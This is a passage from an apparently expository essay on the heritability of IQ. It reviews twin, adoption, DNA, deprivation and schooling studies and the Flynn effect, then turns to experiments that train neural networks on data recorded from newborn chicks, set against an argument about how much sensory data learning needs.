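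Haworth and colleagues explain the rise in heritability by gene-environment correlation, the tendency of people with different genes to seek or receive different environments. A child who finds reading easy reads more, chooses friends who read and takes harder courses. Small genetic differences then grow into larger differences in ability, in large part through these experiences.

*Explaining the Increasing Heritability of Cognitive Ability Across Development* (Briley and Tucker-Drob, 2013) distinguishes two processes that could produce the rise in heritability. In innovation, genes that previously had no effect on intelligence begin to affect it, while in amplification, genes that already affected it have a larger effect. Haworth and colleagues' explanation is a form of amplification, and they support it with evidence that genes mostly keep children's relative ability stable during the school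 years.

The study has some weaknesses. It compared different people at each age, and the six studies it combined used different tests. Their results also vary more than the steady progression in the table suggests. The simple formula gives a heritability of 0.70 for Australian twins aged about 16 but only 0.50 for the Dutch sample, whose average age was 18. The oldest group is also mostly teenagers, and there were too few pairs over 34 to analyse.

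Studies using other methods also support the rise. Mollon (2018) estimated genetic relatedness among 6,634 people in Philadelphia aged 8 to 21 and found that the genetic variation in general intelligence increased between childhood and early adulthood. PsyPost's *Groundbreaking study reveals the impact of genetics on IQ scores over time* describes a study that followed young identical twins raised in different homes and found that their IQs grew more alike as they got older.

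The psychologist Thomas Bouchard concluded in a 2013 review that the heritability of intelligence levels off at about 0.80 by age 18 to 20, with shared environment explaining about 0.10 of the variance. His heritability estimate is higher than the one Haworth and colleagues reported for 17-year-olds, though correcting theirs for the similarity of spouses would bring the two closer.

### Identical twins raised apart

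Identical twins raised in unrelated homes seem to offer a simpler test. If they share nothing but their genes, the correlation between their IQs is an estimate of heritability, with no need for doubling. Bouchard led the best-known study of such twins, which began in Minnesota in 1979. He and his colleagues gave more than 100 sets of separated twins or triplets a week of psychological and medical tests. In *Sources of human psychological differences* (1990), they attributed about 70 per cent of the variation in IQ to genetic variation.

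On average, the 49 identical pairs in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Special Mental Abilities* (Bouchard, Segal and Lykken, 1990) had parted at about four months old and met again at 30. In an earlier British study by James Shields, 25 pairs parted in their first year and six in their second, but a few parted as late as age seven, eight or nine, according to the mathematician David Bessis in *Twins reared apart do not exist*. The psychologist Jay Joseph argues in *The 2023 Cremieux Reared-Apart Twin IQ Figure* that the twins in these studies did not grow up apart by any reasonable definition.

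Bessis adds that even twins separated at birth shared a womb. Alcohol, lead or infection during pregnancy can lower the intelligence of both. This matters less in an ordinary twin study, because fraternal twins also share a womb and the formula counts the effect as shared environment. In a study of separated identical twins, the effect counts as heritability.

The twins also often shared the misfortune that led to their separation. In eight of Shields's pairs, the mother had died, and in other families she was ill or could not look after two babies. The homes that took the children in also tended to be similar. Shields warned that genetic influence might have been less clear if the twins' homes had been radically different. All these problems tend to make the estimate too high for the population as a whole.

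Bessis also excludes the twins reported by the British psychologist Cyril Burt, whose data he considers fabricated. The remaining evidence he examines comes mainly from two studies of 40 to 50 pairs each.

### Joseph's missing comparison

*A Reevaluation of the 1990 “Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart”* (Joseph, 2022) raises a different objection to the Minnesota study. Bouchard's team had also tested fraternal twins raised apart, but the 1990 article left out their IQ correlation. If genes cause the resemblance, separated identical twins should be about twice as alike as separated fraternal twins, so this was the natural comparison to make. Using correlations published after the study ended in 2000, Joseph reports that the two groups' correlations did not differ significantly. He concludes that the study failed the first step in showing that heredity influences IQ.

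Leaving out the comparison group was a fault, but the later result is weaker evidence against heritability than Joseph suggests, because a sample of this size can easily miss a difference. If the true correlations were 0.70 for identical and 0.35 for fraternal twins, which corresponds to a heritability of 70 per cent, the study had only about an even chance of finding a significant difference with the 49 identical and 25 fraternal pairs tested by 1990. With the 126 pairs in a 2007 analysis of the study, the chance would be about three in four. If the true heritability were 50 per cent, the chance with 126 pairs would be only about one in three. The lack of a significant difference therefore counts somewhat against a heritability of 70 per cent but hardly at all against one of 50 per cent.

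Bouchard (2023), in *The Garden of Forking Paths*, rejects Joseph's critique. He argues that Joseph relies on discredited sources to criticize the older studies, lists biases that don't support his argument, and gives no evidence for his accusations of questionable research practices.

### Separated twins with different schooling

*Major IQ differences in identical twins linked to schooling* (Petrova, 2025) describes a 2025 reanalysis of separated identical twins by Jared Horvath and Katie Fabricant. They searched a century of publications for pairs with individual IQ scores and details of each twin's schooling, and found 87. They rated how much schooling differed between the twins in each pair, based on curriculum, teaching methods and number of years.

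| Schooling | Pairs | Average IQ difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 52 | 5.8 | 0.87 |
| Somewhat dissimilar | 25 | 12.1 | 0.80 |
| Very dissimilar | 10 | 15.1 | 0.56 |
| All | 87 | 8.6 | 0.80 |

Identical twins who grow up together differ by about 6 IQ points, and two strangers differ by about 17. Twins raised apart were as alike as twins raised together if their schooling was similar, but differed almost as much as strangers if it was very different. Horvath and Fabricant conclude that no single correlation can represent genetic influence on IQ, because the correlation depends on how much the twins' environments differ.

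The pattern is striking but comes from very few twins. With ten pairs, a correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value from about zero to nearly 0.9. The middle group's figures are also odd. With the usual spread of IQ scores, a correlation of 0.80 implies an average difference of about 7.6 points between twins. The reported average of 12.1 would require scores spread about 60 per cent more widely than normal, which suggests an unusual group of people or tests that were not comparable.

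Schooling may not have caused the differences either. A twin may have stayed at school longer because they were already doing better. Twins with very different schooling often grew up in different countries or social classes, so their diet, health and home life probably also differed. *Schooling impacts IQ*, a newsletter article broadly favourable to the study, stresses that few pairs were very dissimilar and adds that large programmes have rarely produced reliable changes in children's IQ.

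A reader commenting on that article objects that some of the 87 pairs attended the same school for a while or lived close enough to meet. The reader also points to a more informative case from Colombia, where a hospital accidentally swapped babies from two pairs of identical twins, so that one twin from each pair grew up in the capital and the other in a village. The city twins had 16 years of schooling and the village twins had five. According to the comment, the city twins scored 22 and 7 points higher than their identical brothers in the village. Because the swap was accidental, their families' choices are unlikely to have caused the gap, but city and village life differed in much more than schooling.

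### Is fluid intelligence more heritable?

On average, deaf people score close to the norm on performance tests but much lower on verbal ones. This could suggest that genes fix fluid intelligence while experience supplies crystallised intelligence. Cattell's theory also predicts that fluid intelligence is more heritable. He thought that people use their fluid ability to acquire knowledge, so differences in knowledge should reflect the same genes and other influences such as education.

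*On the Nature and Nurture of Intelligence and Specific Cognitive Abilities* (Kan, Wicherts and colleagues, 2013) tested the prediction with data from 23 twin studies of 7,852 people. Most of the studies used the Wechsler scales. Kan and colleagues measured how much each part of the test depends on culture by the share of its questions that test makers had to change when they adapted the test for 13 countries. That share was 35 per cent for vocabulary and 22 per cent for general knowledge, but only 1 per cent for block patterns and zero for the digit memory task.

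Among adults, the parts that depended more on culture tended to be more heritable, the opposite of Cattell's prediction. The correlation between cultural dependence and heritability was 0.40, after correction for differences in how reliably each part measures ability. In children it was 0.30 and not statistically significant. Similarly, in seven studies of adults, verbal IQ was more heritable than performance IQ by a median of 0.07, while five studies of children showed no difference.

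One of the studies followed the same twins from early childhood to young adulthood. The heritability of verbal IQ rose significantly, from 0.46 to 0.84. The heritability of performance IQ rose from 0.64 to 0.74, but this increase was not significant.

The Minnesota twins raised apart took a much wider range of tests, 42 in all, including the Raven matrices. Vocabulary, general knowledge and arithmetic scores had relatively high heritabilities, although these abilities depend heavily on schooling. Kan and colleagues classified the tests in several ways by how much they depend on culture. The more cultural tests were more heritable under each classification, and the difference was almost always significant.

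Kan and colleagues think gene-environment correlation is the best explanation. People who reason well learn more and enter more demanding schools and jobs, where they encounter more words and facts. Their environments then magnify genetic differences in knowledge more than differences in reasoning. Alternatively, everyone in a society may encounter roughly the same words, which would leave less environmental variation in vocabulary. Kan and colleagues doubt this because schools differ so much, but they acknowledge that they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

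The evidence does not support the idea that fluid intelligence is clearly the more heritable kind in adults. Kaufman (2013), in *The Heritability of Intelligence*, goes further and suggests that heritability probably shows how much culture influences a test, not how genetic the test is. That claim is too strong, because the correlation of 0.40 comes from only 11 parts of one family of tests, and the difference between verbal and performance IQ is small and barely significant. Performance IQ is also an imperfect measure of fluid intelligence.

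### Why DNA gives lower estimates

Tucker-Drob, Briley and Harden (2013) wrote that studies of unrelated people's DNA had converged on heritability estimates similar to those from twin studies. Later work found that technical problems and cultural transmission had inflated some of the DNA-based estimates, as the geneticist Sasha Gusev points out in an interview quoted in *Missing Heritability*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

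Most of the DNA evidence concerns educational attainment, or how far people went in school, because this is easy to ask about in a survey. Twin studies estimate its heritability at about 40 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent for adult IQ. The DNA methods described in the essay explain less than 40 per cent of the variation in educational attainment, as the table shows.

| Method | What it measures | Share of variation explained |
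|---|---|---|
| Twin studies | All genetic differences | About 40% |
| Similarity among unrelated people | All common variants | About 21% |
| Polygenic score | Common variants with estimated effects | 14% |
| Same score, within families | Only the direct effects of those variants | About 4% |

A polygenic score adds up the estimated effects of many common variants, which are places where people's DNA often differs by a single letter. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA of up to several million people with their schooling. A variant can predict schooling without causing it. It may be more common in an ancestral group that happens to be richer. It may occur together with variants that do increase schooling, because educated people tend to marry each other. Or it may lead parents to read more to their children, who often inherit it.

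Comparing siblings removes most of these confounders, because each sibling inherits a random selection of their parents' variants. The drop from 14 to 4 per cent, which the essay derives from a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, shows that much of the score's predictive power did not come from direct effects. The 4 per cent is not an estimate of heritability, because a score can also explain little when researchers have not yet estimated the effects of enough variants accurately.

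The same study gives a better comparison for intelligence itself. Turkheimer draws on it to put the heritability of cognitive ability at about 0.23, counting only the direct effects of common genetic variants. That is just over a third of the usual twin estimate.

Variants that standard DNA tests miss, such as rare mutations and stretches of DNA that people carry in different numbers of copies, could account for some of the rest. Natural selection tends to keep harmful variants rare, so if it has favoured intelligence, many of the variants that lower it should be hard to find. A 2017 study that the essay cites estimated that more than half of the genetic variation in intelligence comes from variants like these, which would bring the total close to twin estimates.

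Gusev is unconvinced, citing a 2023 study by Weiner and colleagues which found that rare variants explained an average of only 1.3 per cent of the variation in the traits studied. Other geneticists reply that the study's method detects only some kinds of rare variant. Gusev also thinks selection on these traits has been too weak to keep so much of the variation in rare variants.

Newer methods are designed to avoid this dispute by estimating the total effect of common and rare variants together. One method compares pairs of siblings, who share half of their varying DNA on average, though some pairs share 40 per cent and others 60. If a trait is highly heritable, the pairs that share more should be noticeably more alike. Another method compares children with both of their parents. Gusev says that when Young and colleagues applied this method in 2018, their estimates were on average substantially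 lower than those from twins.

In 2025, Wainschtein and colleagues published an analysis of the complete genomes of nearly 350,000 people in the UK Biobank, a medical database. Averaged over 34 traits, the genomes accounted for about 88 per cent of the heritability that the researchers estimated from relatives in the same database, with rare variants contributing 20 percentage points of this. Rare variants therefore account for a good part of the missing heritability of many traits. But the average does not show that the gap has closed for intelligence, because the traits included bodily measures such as height and the comparison was not with twin estimates. The Biobank also tests reasoning with only 13 questions in two minutes, and the measurement error in such a short test lowers estimates of heritability.

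### What each side concludes

Gusev concludes that twin studies either inflate heritability two- to threefold or measure something fundamentally different from the direct effects of genes. If they inflate it that much, the estimate of 0.66 for 17-year-olds would imply a true heritability between 0.22 and 0.33. He suspects that environmental complications in twin studies explain most of the gap.

Not every such complication would explain the gap between twin and DNA estimates. A reader quoted in *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability* considers whether parents might invest less in an unattractive child, so that genes for looks affect intelligence. If this were common, DNA studies should also link those genes to lower intelligence, so it would raise both estimates. To explain the gap, a complication must make identical twins alike without showing up in DNA studies. This could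 happen if people treated the twins alike simply because they are identical.

Interactions between genes could also explain the gap between twin and DNA estimates. The identical-twin correlation includes their effects, whereas the usual DNA methods add up the effects of single variants. *Heritability* attributes most of the gap for personality to these interactions, but attributes the gap for IQ mainly to the limits of current DNA studies, such as small samples and unmeasured variants. On this view, twin estimates for IQ are roughly right and DNA estimates will rise.

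The twin correlations offer some support for treating IQ differently. If combinations of genes dominated, fraternal twins should be much less than half as alike as identical twins. In the oldest group studied by Haworth and colleagues, they were slightly more than half as alike (0.48 compared with 0.82). However, a shared home or similar parents could be hiding an effect of gene combinations.

### A range for adults

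A defensible range for the heritability of IQ among adults in rich countries is 50 to 70 per cent. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings*, a review of twin and adoption studies, gives 50 to 80 per cent and notes that heritability tends to be higher where more people have access to schooling, health care and enough food. A figure of 80 per cent is possible if the similarity between spouses has lowered twin estimates substantially and unequal treatment of identical and fraternal twins has raised them only slightly.

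The lower limit is less certain. A heritability of around 30 per cent would fit the within-family DNA results, but it would mean that twin studies overestimate heritability by a factor of about two, and nobody has yet identified a bias that large for IQ. A heritability near zero would fit neither the DNA results nor the twin studies.

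## What heritability leaves open, and what deprivation, adoption and schooling show

If genetic differences account for 50 to 70 per cent of the variation in adults' IQ, it is tempting to conclude that experience matters little:

1. Most of the variation in adult IQ goes with genetic differences.
2. So differences in environment have little effect on IQ.
3. So changing children's environments would hardly change their IQ.
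4. So human intelligence owes little to experience, sensory or otherwise.

None of the last three steps in this inference follows from the first, and researchers have seen IQ change considerably when children's surroundings changed. If the inference were sound, it would refute the sensory-data argument on its own.

### An input that everyone receives

Heritability describes how people differ within the range of environments they actually live in. The essay *Heritability* gives the number of arms a person has as an example. Nearly everyone is born with two, and most of the variation comes from accidents, so the heritability of arm number can be low even though growing arms depends on genes.

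Something can also be essential to intelligence yet explain none of the variation in it. Severe iodine deficiency in pregnancy can cause intellectual disability in the child, but in a country where every pregnant woman gets enough iodine, iodine explains none of the differences in IQ. Light may be similar. Suppose a country kept a random half of its children in the dark and this harmed their intelligence. The heritability of IQ there would fall sharply, although nobody's genes had changed. Twin studies of sighted children can't show what would happen in that country, so step 4 fails.

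### How much room a heritability of 0.8 leaves

Step 2 fails because a small share of the variance can still be a large number of IQ points. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so one has to take a square root to get back to points:

```
heritability 0.8:  √(1 − 0.8) × 15 =  6.7 points
heritability 0.5:  √(1 − 0.5) × 15 = 10.6 points
```

Even if heritability is 0.8, the non-genetic influences on IQ have a standard deviation of 6.7 points. Someone whose environment is one standard deviation better than average scores about 13 points higher than a person with the same genes whose environment is one standard deviation worse than average.

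That calculation somewhat overstates the environment's effect, because the remaining variance includes test error. If error accounts for 0.10 of the variance, the real influences have a standard deviation of 4.7 points. Some of these influences will be accidents of development that no parent or school could control.

Heritability also doesn't reflect changes that affect everyone equally, which is a further problem for Step 3. If a better diet added 10 points to everyone's IQ, the average would rise from 100 to 110, but the gap between any two people and the correlations between twins would stay the same. A twin study would find the same heritability before and after.

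*Family environment and the malleability of cognitive ability* (Kendler, Turkheimer and colleagues, 2015) describes an old adoption study by Skodak and Skeels. At 13, the adopted children had an average IQ of about 108, while the biological mothers who took a test averaged 85.7. The children's scores correlated at 0.31 with their biological mothers' scores and at about zero with their adoptive parents'. Adoption seems to have raised the whole group's scores while leaving the children's ranking partly dependent on their genes. The size of the rise is doubtful. Critics argued that the tests underestimated the mothers and that abler children were more likely to stay in the study, and about a third of the gap reflects the general rise in scores between the two generations.

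### Differences between populations

High heritability within two groups doesn't explain why their averages differ. The geneticist Richard Lewontin illustrated this with a gardener who plants one handful of mixed seed in rich soil and another from the same bag in poor soil. The soil within each plot is uniform, so all the differences in height there are genetic, but the difference in average height between the plots comes entirely from the soil.

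In *How heritability misleads about race*, the philosopher Ned Block applies this reasoning to the gap of about 15 IQ points between white and black Americans. He points out that the environments of black Americans might lower their average by more than 15 points, in which case any genetic difference would favour them. He claims only that this is possible, not that it is likely, and that people on both sides of the debate overlook it.

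The same reasoning applies to blind and sighted people. The heritability of IQ among sighted people, however high, can't show how much of any IQ difference between the two groups comes from lack of sight, so researchers have to compare the groups to find out.

### When genes choose the environment

In 1973, the psychologist Arthur Jensen used heritability to argue that environment alone could hardly explain large gaps between groups. If non-genetic influences have a standard deviation of 6.7 points, then for environment alone to explain a 15-point gap, the lower-scoring group's average environment would have to be worse than the environments of about 99 per cent of people in the other group.

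*Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects* (Flynn and Dickens, 2001) describes how James Flynn challenged this calculation. He had shown in 1987 that in one country after another, each generation outscored the previous one by 9 to 20 points. Genes can't change that fast, so the cause had to be environmental. But by Jensen's method, a 20-point rise would require the average environment to improve by three standard deviations, which would put the new generation's average environment in roughly the top 0.1% of the old generation's. Since the rise did happen, the method must contain a false assumption.

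The economist William Dickens proposed that the false assumption is that people's environments are unrelated to their genes. The model he built with Flynn relies instead on gene-environment correlation, which may also explain why heritability rises with age. In their basketball example, a slightly taller and quicker child plays more, joins the team and receives coaching, so most of the child's advantage comes from practice. An identical twin in another town would probably follow the same path, so a twin study would attribute the effect of practice to genes.

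Such a genetic effect may have little to do with the brain, as Jencks's example of red hair, quoted in *Heritability*, shows. If a society despised and neglected red-haired children, they might grow up with low IQs, and genes for red hair would look like genes for IQ.

A stripped-down version of the model, with invented numbers, shows why genes benefit more than passing events do. Suppose that 70 per cent of any advantage carries over to the next year, because doing well leads to better surroundings:

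```
advantage this year = 0.7 × advantage last year
                      + lasting influences + this year's luck
```

A gene might add 3 points every year, while a teaching programme might add 3 points a year for three years and then stop.

| Year | Gene | Three-year programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 9.7 | 0.5 |

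The gene's advantage approaches 10 points, 7 of which come from the surroundings it has led to. The programme's effect fades once it ends, as the effects of many real programmes do. If lasting genetic differences and each year's luck varied equally widely between people, genes would end up accounting for 85 per cent of the variation:

```
genes:         1 / (1 − 0.7)²  = 11.1
yearly luck:   1 / (1 − 0.7²)  =  2.0
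heritability:  11.1 / (11.1 + 2.0) ≈ 0.85
```

A lasting improvement in everyone's environment is multiplied by the same factor as the effect of a gene. In this example, an improvement worth 6 points a year would eventually raise the average by 20 points. Flynn and Dickens add a "social multiplier". When some people become better at a task, they raise the standard others have to meet, and the average rises again.

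On this account, intelligence can be highly heritable even if people learn nearly everything from experience, because genes act largely by leading people to different experiences.

The evidence for the Dickens and Flynn model is incomplete. Critics objected that Dickens and Flynn had not shown that the match between genes and environment is strong or grows with age. Brookings' *A Response to Recent Critics of Dickens and Flynn* (2016) answers that the rise of heritability with age is evidence for this, and that Jensen explained the rise in the same way. In his account, parents first supply both the genes and the home, other people then react to the child's abilities, and later the child chooses their own surroundings. But the model was partly designed to explain that rise, so the rise can't be an independent test of it. *Evocative effects on the early caregiving environment of genetic factors*,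 an adoption study, looked for effects of children's genes on how warmly parents treat them, though it acknowledges that warmth may not be the right thing to measure.

### A randomised trial in Bucharest

The best evidence that early surroundings affect intelligence comes from Romania, where tens of thousands of children lived in state institutions. Earlier studies of institutions generally found that children adopted later had lower IQs, according to the review *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*. But adoptive parents may have chosen the brightest babies first. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided this problem by assigning children to foster care at random.

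The researchers first assessed the children at an average age of 22 months. There was almost no foster care in Bucharest, so they recruited and paid foster families themselves. The other children received the usual care, which for many meant staying in the institution. The trial ended when the children were four and a half, and local authorities took over the foster homes.

Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022), in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, tested 95 of these children at 18, along with 40 Romanians who had never lived in an institution. They compared the children by the group they were originally assigned to, regardless of where they had lived since. The estimated gains in the table differ slightly from what simple subtraction would give because the method accounts for people too impaired to complete the test.

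| Measure | Foster care | Usual care | Estimated gain | Never in an institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full IQ | 73.5 | 64.7 | 9.0 | 94.8 |
| Verbal comprehension | 76.4 | 65.9 | 11.1 | 95.0 |
| Processing speed | 79.2 | 71.9 | 7.8 | 95.7 |
| Working memory | 81.8 | 74.4 | 7.9 | 97.0 |
| Perceptual reasoning | 76.8 | 71.3 | 6.1 | 96.0 |

The gain in full IQ had lasted nearly 14 years after the trial ended, but with so few participants, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 17 points. The fostered group still scored about 21 points below the Romanians who had grown up in families, so foster care fell far short of undoing the damage. Institutions may not explain the whole gap, because those families may have differed in other ways, such as care during pregnancy.

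Perceptual reasoning is the closest of these measures to fluid intelligence, and its gain was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether fluid ability rose. Nor do the results show that foster care improved only knowledge and speed. The estimates for verbal comprehension and perceptual reasoning are each uncertain by 7 or 8 points either way, so the 5-point difference between them could easily be due to chance.

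Foster care changed many things at once. Humphreys and colleagues found that the quality of care in early childhood statistically accounted for about half of the IQ gain, and the security of the child's attachment to a caregiver for 71 per cent. These shares overlap, so they can't be added together. Height, weight and head size did not account for a significant part of the gain, which is some evidence against nutrition as the explanation. However, the researchers randomised only the placement, and they accept that food, school or neighbourhood could have contributed.

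Theamount of raw sensory data can't easily explain the gain, because children in institutions also receive light and sound all day. The biggest change was having a reliable adult who talked and responded to them. A defender of the sensory-data argument could reply that institutions are also dull, and *Associations between physical growth and general cognitive functioning in international adoptees* lists poor sensory stimulation among their faults, along with poor language, rigid routines and too few caregivers. That reply is fair if the defender means novel or useful data, but it no longer relies on the total amount of raw data, which is the basis of the comparison with language models.

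### Romanian children adopted in Britain

After Nicolae Ceaușescu's regime fell in 1989, British families adopted Romanian children from institutions where food was short, hygiene was very poor and children spent their days in cots. Most of the children had entered the institutions in their first weeks of life. The date of the revolution largely determined how long each child stayed, which makes this a better natural experiment than most adoption studies.

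In *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation*, Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues (2017) followed 165 Romanian adoptees and 52 children adopted within Britain. Of the Romanian children, 67 had spent less than six months in an institution or had never lived in one, and 98 had spent six to 43 months there. Children with less than six months of deprivation did about as well as the British adoptees. Among those with longer deprivation, an IQ below 80 was far more common than among the British adoptees at ages 6 and 11, but no longer significantly more common by ages 22 to 25.

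Sonuga-Barke and colleagues interpret this as recovery from cognitive impairment, though problems with attention and social behaviour persisted in the same group. But an IQ cut-off of 80 is a crude measure, because someone with an IQ of 85 counts as unimpaired even if it would otherwise have been 96.

A brain-scan study of some of the same adults suggests that such gaps remained. *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure* (Mackes, Golm and colleagues, 2020) compared 67 Romanian adoptees with 21 British ones. The Romanian group's IQ was 11.4 points lower and their brains were 8.6 per cent smaller, with a further reduction of about 0.27 per cent for each month in an institution. The British group is small, and people who volunteer for a scan may not represent the rest. Even so, the evidence supports normal rates of impairment, not full recovery.

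The adult IQ scores came from just two subtests, block patterns and vocabulary, so they can't show whether fluid intelligence recovered more or less than knowledge did.

Mackes and colleagues tried to rule out hunger as the cause of the smaller brains. A child's weight at adoption did not significantly predict adult brain volume, though the relation was close to significance, and the effect of deprivation remained after adjusting for weight. But nobody had recorded what the children ate, and *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* notes that children can catch up completely in height without catching up in other respects. Poor nutrition therefore remains a possible cause alongside neglect.

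The partial recovery fits several views, including the quantity claim. A 24-year-old who spent two years in a cot has spent 22 years elsewhere, so even if they received no useful data in the institution, they would be missing less than a tenth of the usual total. If quantity is what matters, the early gap should shrink with age, as it did. A lasting gap of 11 points would be harder to explain by the total amount of data, and would suggest that the timing of the missing experience matters, as it does for deaf children who get their first language late.

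### Swedish brothers raised apart

Most children never experience anything like a Romanian institution. To study the effect of ordinary differences between homes, Kendler and colleagues searched Swedish national registers and found 436 sets of full brothers in which the biological parents had raised one brother and adoptive parents another. The army had tested the men's IQ at 18 to 20, before deciding where they would serve.

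The adopted brothers averaged 96.9 and the others 92.0. After adjusting for families with several sons in the study, the advantage was 4.4 points. In 2,341 sets of half-brothers, it was 3.2 points.

The size of the gain depended on how the adoptive parents' education compared with the biological parents'. When the adoptive parents were at least two and a half steps better educated on a five-step scale, the adopted brother scored 7.6 points higher on average. When they were at least two steps less educated, he scored 3.8 points lower. This reversal is hard to explain if adoption agencies had simply picked the more promising boy.

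But parental education explains only part of the average gain. Each step in education was associated with 1.7 points, and adoptive parents were on average 0.6 steps ahead, which accounts for about 1 point. The other 3.4 points were associated with being adopted, for reasons the study didn't measure. Swedish agencies screened adoptive parents, so their homes may have been better in ways other than education. Parents who gave up one son may also have been struggling while they raised the other. Babies with obvious disabilities may have been less likely to be adopted, which would make the benefit of adoption look larger than it was.

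None of this conflicts with high heritability. If non-genetic influences have a standard deviation of 6.7 points, a gain of 4.4 points requires homes about two thirds of a standard deviation better, which is quite possible when agencies choose the parents. The adopted men's scores correlated about equally with the education of the parents who raised them (0.18) and that of the biological parents they had never lived with (0.20).

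Kendler and colleagues analysed one overall IQ score, so their study can't separate fluid from crystallised ability. It also shows only that the gain lasted to early adulthood. Turkheimer told HealthDay (*Adopted kids' average IQ higher than non-adopted siblings*, 2015) that he suspected the gain had many small causes, such as nutrition, schools, neighbourhoods and how parents and children get on, and doubted that anyone could single out one of them. He also mentioned that better-off parents talk and read to their children more. More sensory data is unlikely to be the cause, since both brothers could presumably see and hear from birth.

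### What a year of school adds

School is the only one of these influences that governments provide to nearly everyone, and estimates of its effect are based on far more people. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 data sets with more than 600,000 participants. It included only studies that accounted in some way for the fact that cleverer children stay at school longer.

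| Method | Gain per extra year of education |
|---|---|
| Comparing people with the same IQ in childhood | 1.2 points |
| Comparing people before and after a change in the school-leaving age | 2.1 points |
| Comparing children born just before and after the cut-off for starting school | 5.2 points |

The highest estimate comes mainly from children tested while still at school, so some of that gain may fade. The other two come largely from adults, many tested decades later, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no sign that the benefit disappeared with age.

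The cut-off method is useful here because it separates the effect of schooling from that of time spent awake. Two children born a few days apart have received almost the same amount of sensory data, but one may have had a year more of school. Cahan and Cohen (1989) applied the method to pupils in Jerusalem's Hebrew-language state primary schools, estimating separately how much a year of age and a year of schooling added to test scores. Schooling was the main reason scores rose as children grew older, especially on verbal tests. A year of age raised scores less than a year of schooling did, although it brings thousands of hours of seeing and hearing.

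Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found gains on every broad type of test, including fluid reasoning, but higher scores on many tests don't prove that general intelligence (*g*) rose. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) examined this in 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took ten different tests at 70. The scores best fitted a model in which education improved particular skills directly, without raising *g*. For example, lessons in vocabulary or in reasoning about shapes may each raise a person's score on one test without making them better at everything.

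Short-term gains on fluid tests are easy to overrate. *Improved Intelligence, Literacy and Mathematic Skills Following School-Based Intervention* reports that foster children improved on every part of the Wechsler scales during two years of tailored help at school, most of all on perceptual reasoning. The study had no comparison group, so practice with the test or ordinary variation could have produced some of the improvement.

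School is another example of an input that heritability does not measure. Where the law requires every child to attend school for ten years, those years explain almost none of the variation in IQ, even if each adds several points.

### Identical twins who read differently

Schooling includes many kinds of learning. In *Does Learning to Read Improve Intelligence?*, Ritchie, Bates and Plomin (2015) tried to isolate the effect of reading. They studied 1,890 pairs of British identical twins, tested several times between the ages of 7 and 16. Twins in a pair have the same genes and home, so these factors can't explain why one reads better than the other.

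The twin who read better at one age tended to score higher on intelligence tests later, even after the researchers adjusted for existing differences in intelligence. This held for both nonverbal and verbal tests, so the advantage wasn't only a larger vocabulary. The effects were modest, and the design can't rule out that something only one twin experienced, such as an illness or a poor teacher, affected reading first and intelligence later. It is also uncertain whether *g* itself rose, for the same reason as with schooling.

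The twins' reading ability explained the association, but the amount they read did not. Children's reports of how much they read are less accurate than a reading test, so the study may have underestimated the effect of amount. Still, the result suggests that children benefited more from learning to read well than from seeing more text. Fluent readers may be better able to follow an abstract argument, or may get more from the same lesson.

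### The rise in scores over generations

The largest environmental effect on IQ scores is their rise over the twentieth century, often called the Flynn effect. Flynn and Dickens cite indirect evidence that it began in Britain with people born as early as 1872. They suggest that better schooling, food and disease control drove it until about 1950. After that, scores in Britain and the United States hardly rose on tests close to school subjects, such as arithmetic, but rose greatly on matrices, block patterns and finding what two things have in common. Flynn and Dickens tentatively suggest that smaller families, more demanding jobs and more challenging leisure caused this by encouraging people to think abstractly.

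On the usual reading of those tests, fluid ability rose far more than acquired knowledge. But James Flynn, in *Beyond the Flynn Effect*, doubts that it rose as much as the scores suggest. Scored against current norms, people in 1900 would have had an average IQ between 50 and 70, which would make most of them intellectually disabled, and they plainly weren't. He also notes that an 18-point difference over two generations should be obvious when parents and children talk, but it isn't.

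Flynn adds that scores on the parts of the Wechsler children's test rose independently of one another. If *g* had risen, scores should have risen most on the parts that depend on it most. People probably became much better at certain kinds of abstract problem while their general intelligence rose less, or hardly at all.

The rise has not continued everywhere. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) found that Norwegian conscripts' test scores rose for men born up to the mid-1970s and declined for those born later. Both trends appeared among brothers from the same families, so a change in which families had children can't explain them. The causes of the rise can evidently weaken or stop within a generation.

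Researchers can't say how much nutrition, health, schooling and habits of thought each contributed, because they all changed over the same decades. The amount of sensory data is the easiest cause to dismiss, because people born in 1872 had the same optic nerves as people born in 1972 and used them for about as many hours. *Schooling impacts IQ* lists the spread of visual media as a possible cause, but a child watching television receives roughly as much data through the eyes as a child watching a street, so any benefit would have to come from the content.

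## Experiments that give machines the data of children and animals

Blind and sighted people differ in their brains and in how others teach them, so comparing the two groups varies the learner as well as the data. With machines, researchers can hold the data fixed and vary the learner. They record what a child or an animal sees or hears, train a network on the recording and test what it has learned. If the network does as well as the child, the child's brain need not be an unusually efficient learner. If the network does much worse, either the brain has some advantage or the recording leaves out something important.

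### Newborn chicks in a virtual chamber

*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) used chicks because an experimenter can control everything a chick sees from the moment it hatches. In Wood's original experiment, chicks hatched in darkness and lived alone in chambers where the only object was a virtual shape on a screen, rotating through 60 degrees. A week later, they saw this object from new angles on one screen and an unfamiliar object on another. Chicks stay near objects they have imprinted on, so a trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time with the familiar object. The chicks did well on all 11 new ranges of angles, even though rotating one of these objects can change its image more than swapping it for the other.

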